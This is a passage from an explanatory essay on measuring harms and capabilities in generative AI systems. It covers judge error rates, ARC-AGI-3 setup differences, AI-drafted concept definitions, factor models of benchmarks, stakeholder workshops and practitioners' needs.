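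The other main cause is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response is harmful. The true failure rate, α, is the share of responses that are harmful according to the definition. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

Correctly flagged responses make up TPR × α of the total. Harmless responses are a share of 1 − α, so mistaken flags add FPR × (1 − α). On average, the reported rate is the sum of the two:

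expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the study's example, two systems have the same true failure rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its mistakes differ between the two systems. The error rates below follow from the figures Chouldechova and colleagues give.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
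| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected rate | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse, although the two systems are equally safe. Larger samples only make the false difference look more certain. With 1,000 responses from each system, the 14-point gap would be more than six times its standard error.

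If evaluators know the judge's error rates for each system, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (expected rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. But if they know only the judge's average error rates across the two systems, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, the same correction gives about 38% for System A and 62% for System B. The false gap then grows from 14 points to 23. This strongly supports the study's recommendation that researchers report a judge's performance separately for each system, and for each testing method where that matters.

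Such differences between judges occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published test in which a judge using fixed rules gave failure rates of 24% for one Claude model and 40% for another. An AI judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. If both judges were supposed to apply the same definition, at least one must have been badly wrong about at least one model.

Mistakes matter even more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the true rate of stereotyping in ChatSearch is 2.3%, and a judge catches 90% of real cases but also flags 5% of harmless responses. The expected measured rate is about 7%, three times the true rate, and roughly 70% of the flagged responses are harmless.

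Using the same procedure for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A benchmark that is valid for one version of a system can become invalid for the next if the developers include its questions in the training data. Conversely, a fair comparison may require different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where evaluators would need one definition but separate procedures for English and French.

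The 2024 claim is therefore only partly right. The framework works well for the first condition, because evaluators who write down the amount and the population can see that one rate covers a single attempt and another covers 392. It helps less with the second, because the tests on Systems A and B could have identical descriptions in every cell of the framework and the comparison would still be wrong. Evaluators can discover this only by checking the judge's decisions on each system.

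### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the Microsoft papers don't discuss, raise the same problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal points out in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results from the benchmark's makers, ARC Prize, that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

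The setups differ mainly in what the model can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier model, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The earlier model's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

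ARC Prize treats these scores as answers to different questions. The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted setup tests how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. In the framework's terms, the target parameters differ, so 100% and 70.3% can both be correct. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score would repeat the mistake in the survival example.

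The choice of setup has also been disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) presented the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, as a puzzle, since it had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the model did far better when it could retain its reasoning. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, so coping with those conditions is part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. More test runs can show how much the setup changes the score, but they can't settle whether that ability belongs in the definition of what is being measured.

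## What the framework leaves open and what has been tried since

Chouldechova and colleagues name three gaps in their framework. It sets out what evaluators have to specify but not how to specify it, it doesn't help them choose what to measure, and it doesn't explain how to interpret a result or which decisions the result should inform. A team could therefore fill in every cell for ChatSearch and still have a poor definition of stereotyping, or have a sound figure and not know how to use it.

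### Drafting a definition with AI

Turning a broad concept into an explicit definition is slow because evaluators have to put intuitions into words, list the forms the concept can take and decide which borderline cases count. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could write a first draft of the definition. Seven of the paper's nine authors had also signed the 2024 proposal.

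They wanted each definition in a fixed format of patterns with blanks and a list of defined values for each blank. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a target group and expresses hate towards it. The target group might be a religion or a race, and the expression of hate might be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals or disease.

Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, to define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, which concerns empathy in conversations between people and AI. They tried two methods on each concept. The direct method gives the model a single prompt containing the format and the criteria for a good definition. The multi-agent method imitates how researchers work. One agent reviews the literature, a panel of simulated experts (eleven for hate-based rhetoric) proposes examples and theories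 over several rounds, and two more agents write and criticize drafts. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues converted a published definition of each concept into the same format.

Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, each took one concept, spent about 15 hours on it and scored its three definitions from 1 to 5. The last three rows of the table concern the record of how a definition was developed, which the direct method does not produce.

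| | Hate: direct | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: published | Empathy: direct | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Link to observable things | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Traceable sources and decisions | – | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance to the people concerned | – | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

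In the first three rows, the AI drafts matched or beat the published definitions on every score except one, the clarity of the multi-agent draft on empathy. But the comparison was uneven, because both AI methods had the scoring criteria in their instructions, while the published definitions came from papers with other aims. Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating the published definitions as a gold standard. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got the lowest possible score for clarity.

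The more elaborate method didn't reliably produce better definitions. Its advantage is that it leaves a record people can check, although the published work scored higher for traceable sources on both concepts.

The main fault in the AI drafts was internal inconsistency. The multi-agent draft on hate-based rhetoric defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then left some of them out of the values and added migration status, which wasn't in the definition. Annotators working from the values would miss groups the definition covers. Another draft identified emotional support by searching for phrases such as "here for you" or the word "understand". A program can easily apply that rule, but the rule would also count "I don't understand" as support.

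Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts lead to better labels or whether practitioners find the work easier with them. Their results support using AI to produce a draft for people to correct, which is all they recommend. The method also covers only one cell of the framework, the definition of the concept, so it does not provide a sampling design.

### Inferring capabilities from scores

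Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the benchmark review, argues that validity needs formal statistical models. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), applies the convergent and discriminant tests to whole benchmarks. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together, and they should track each other more closely than they track scores on history trivia. Otherwise the mathematics scores may reflect only general performance.

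Psychologists study such patterns with latent factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities:

score = (weight 1 × capability 1) + (weight 2 × capability 2) + … + error

Software estimates the weights and capabilities from the correlations among scores. With language models, though, the strongest "capability" may simply be size, because larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Kearns therefore adds a second equation, in which size explains part of each capability:

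capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Kearns also replaces the straight-line relationship between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, since a model can't score above 100% and can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here c is the score from guessing, and z rises with the relevant capabilities. On two-option questions, c is 0.5, so a model with z = 0 would score 75%.

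The data were scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic to detecting sarcasm. In the plain factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With both the curve and size added, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the single dominant factor to be an illusion. But a version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be responsible for the change. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but other measures of fit got slightly worse.

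Kearns then hid one task at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method. The thesis's abstract describes this as higher predictive accuracy, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task.

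This approach starts with scores and derives concepts from them, while the framework starts with concepts. The first factor has its largest weights on tasks such as counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films. Somebody still has to decide what that combination represents and whether it is worth measuring. The method also needs scores from many systems, so it can't help a team with one search assistant. It is more useful for checking whether an existing benchmark measures anything distinct.

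### Who chooses the definition

Chouldechova and colleagues compare choosing what to measure with formulating a machine learning problem, which can greatly affect how fair the resulting model is. Their framework lets evaluators revise what they measure after seeing results, but the researchers say this falls well short of solving the problem.

The choice of definition can make a large difference to the labels. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts under pairs of definitions and checked how well one set of labels predicted the other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than knowing how common each label is. For hate-based rhetoric, scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. For empathy, labels from the two AI-drafted definitions predicted each other at about 0.3, but neither set scored above 0.17 in either direction when paired with labels from the published definition, partly because that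 definition uses rating scales and the drafts use categories. Even so, two teams could both say they measure empathy and record quite different things.

Interpretive scholars in political science have long objected to leaving this choice to researchers. Frederic Schaffer (2016) argues that Adcock and Collier's article takes a one-sided approach to concepts, "privileging those meanings of a concept that are important to the researcher" over the meanings that matter to the people under study. Mark Bevir and Asaf Kedar (2008) similarly complained that a 1999 article by Collier and Adcock neglected people's own accounts of themselves.

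Adcock, who discusses both criticisms, finds the complaint about the 1999 article frustrating because the article explicitly allowed that a definition of democracy may need to reflect the views of the people under study. Adcock argues that Schaffer is also one-sided, because he calls the approach "positivist" although none of the scholars in question describe themselves that way.

But Adcock concedes that the 2001 article was less open to interpretive work than the earlier one, and regrets not saying so in it. Adcock would now change the subtitle to name only the two groups the article covers, researchers who compare variables and researchers who study selected cases.

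The concession doesn't undermine the framework, since evaluators who report a rate of stereotyping are clearly measuring something. Schaffer's charge is harder to dismiss, because a company can follow Adcock and Collier's advice and justify its definition by its own goals, which may differ from those of the people its product describes.

### Bringing other people into the definition

Microsoft Research and its collaborators tried to involve those people in two studies. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) began with an existing definition of erasure, which is roughly speech that disempowers a social group by treating people as more alike than they are. The definition lists twelve patterns, such as denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering.

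Twenty-three people each attended one of six two-hour workshops in New York. They described their own experiences, gave examples and labelled sample sentences before seeing the full definition. Their examples matched six of the twelve patterns. They accepted the other six when shown them, but this is weak support, because Nguyen and colleagues noticed that participants tended to call the definition reasonable once they had seen it.

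The definition counts denying a group access as erasure, but participants did not think an announcement for a women-only event erased anyone. They changed their minds when the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, because this implied that trans women are not women. Participants also thought the definition left out failures to credit a group's cultural contributions, such as a company repackaging mahjong for white buyers as an original creation. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this pattern.

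One objection affects what the framework counts as an instance, as well as the concept. Participants discussed a system that writes love stories about heterosexual couples whenever the user doesn't specify. A single such story erases nobody, but one participant said that a hundred in a row would. An evaluator who labels responses one at a time can't detect this, however large the sample. The evaluator would have to treat a set of responses as the instance.

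The researchers still decided which objections to accept. Some participants said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" erase people by giving others a reason not to listen to them. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the concept should cover this, because the labels refer to political positions rather than marginalized groups. Different participants might have argued the point more strongly, since this group leaned liberal and 17 of the 23 were aged 25 to 34. The researchers stopped before building an instrument, so nobody knows whether the changes would improve measurements.

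In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for judging whether such images are culturally appropriate. They held workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants judged images of six objects from their cultures, including a guide cane and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala. The researchers turned participants' comments into lists of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to count as appropriate.

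For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria. Its list for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment, overlapped substantially with the community's. But its criteria for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also had preferences that could not be inferred from facts alone. For example, notetakers come with either standard or braille keyboards, and blind participants wanted images to show the braille kind.

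Members of a community do not always agree. Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop images, and Johnson and colleagues left out highly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape, which they acknowledge could favour dominant views. The finished criteria matched the majority's judgement on more than 80% of the images, but the researchers had used those same judgements to write the criteria.

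The researchers then had GPT-4o apply the criteria to 300 new images. It agreed with a researcher on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. Agreement was 83% for the racing boat, but the researcher had rejected all 50 boat images, so every one that GPT-4o accepted was a mistake. Agreement also varied by criterion. It was 98% on whether a cane was white but only 39% on whether braille was valid. Many of the criteria GPT-4o judged badly were highly important to participants, so some of what the workshops added to the definition was lost in operationalization. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to check them on each criterion.

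In both studies, the researchers chose the concepts, erasure and cultural appropriateness, before involving participants, so the studies address who defines a concept more than who decides what to measure. Johnson and colleagues also recognize that workshops can't cover thousands of communities. They suggest showing people AI-drafted criteria and doing more intensive work where the draft is badly wrong.

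### From a score to a decision

The Microsoft group and its collaborators have done the least work on the last of the three gaps, interpreting results and acting on them. They have tested ways of writing and revising definitions, but on this gap they have mainly offered advice. Much of that advice comes from *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems for harms such as stereotyping. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, before the shared standard appeared, so they show what practitioners needed but not whether the standard helps.

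One participant described getting a number from a test and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" The ChatSearch team would face the same question about its 2.3%. It could compare the figure with last month's or a competitor's, and the framework would help it check that the comparison was fair. But whether 2.3% is too high to release the product depends on how much harm each response does and what it would take to prevent it, and the framework covers neither.

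Harvey and colleagues recommend that the makers of a test publish the range of scores it gives on known datasets and explain what a score of, for instance, 0.3 means compared with 0.8. They took these ideas from clinical research and did not try them on AI evaluations. This information would make a score easier to interpret, but a team would still need to set its own threshold.

Practitioners also wanted results they could act on. Some put off measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it. That is a reasonable use of limited time, but it may leave the harms that nobody knows how to fix unmeasured. Another participant's organization preferred a short list of tests that a system must pass before release, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". Such a list can support a decision directly, but it doesn't measure how common a problem is in any population. Wallach and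 colleagues warn that better measurements will not inevitably improve how people develop, use or regulate these systems.

### Cost and adoption

Some people in machine learning have told Wallach and colleagues that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. They reply that such tests are no longer good enough now that more and more systems operate in the real world, and that risks are hard to compare without a standard. Interviews by Harvey and colleagues give this reply some support. The 12 participants knew of public tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but at most one or two of them used any one test, and all 12 had rejected at least one as unsuitable.

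The interviewees are probably not typical. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and got one interview, and they suspect that people who had struggled with public tests were more willing to talk. Many participants had built their own tests from private data, which may work well for their makers but can't be checked by outsiders.

Wallach and colleagues tell people who say they already think about their assumptions that writing them down "shouldn't be a heavy lift". But the later paper by Agarwal and colleagues describes the same step as cognitively demanding and resource-intensive. Both can be true, because writing down a definition is easy for someone who has already worked it out. However, seven of Harvey's 12 participants complained of tests whose concepts had no clear definition or no basis in theory, which suggests that many test makers haven't worked out their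 definitions.

Others object that they have no time or budget to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework doesn't require this, though it is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. They don't estimate the cost. Nguyen and colleagues paid participants $75 each, or $1,725 in total, to review one definition in one city. A large company could easily afford that, even including staff time, but the cost would grow with every concept, language and community.

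Wallach and colleagues agree that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, but say the same of any other way to improve evaluation. They compare separating definitions from instruments to earlier separations in computing, such as IBM's decision in the 1960s to separate the logical structure of its System/360 computers from the physical machines. The comparison shows that this kind of separation can be useful, but IBM was designing its own product, while a shared standard for evaluation needs many competing organizations to make the same effort.

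Clearer definitions of concepts such as stereotyping would not remove some of the obstacles Harvey and colleagues found. Participants lacked time to look for existing tests, or couldn't use a dataset because of its licence. One had promised customers not to disclose their data outside the company, which raised security problems with public tools, especially those that weren't open source.
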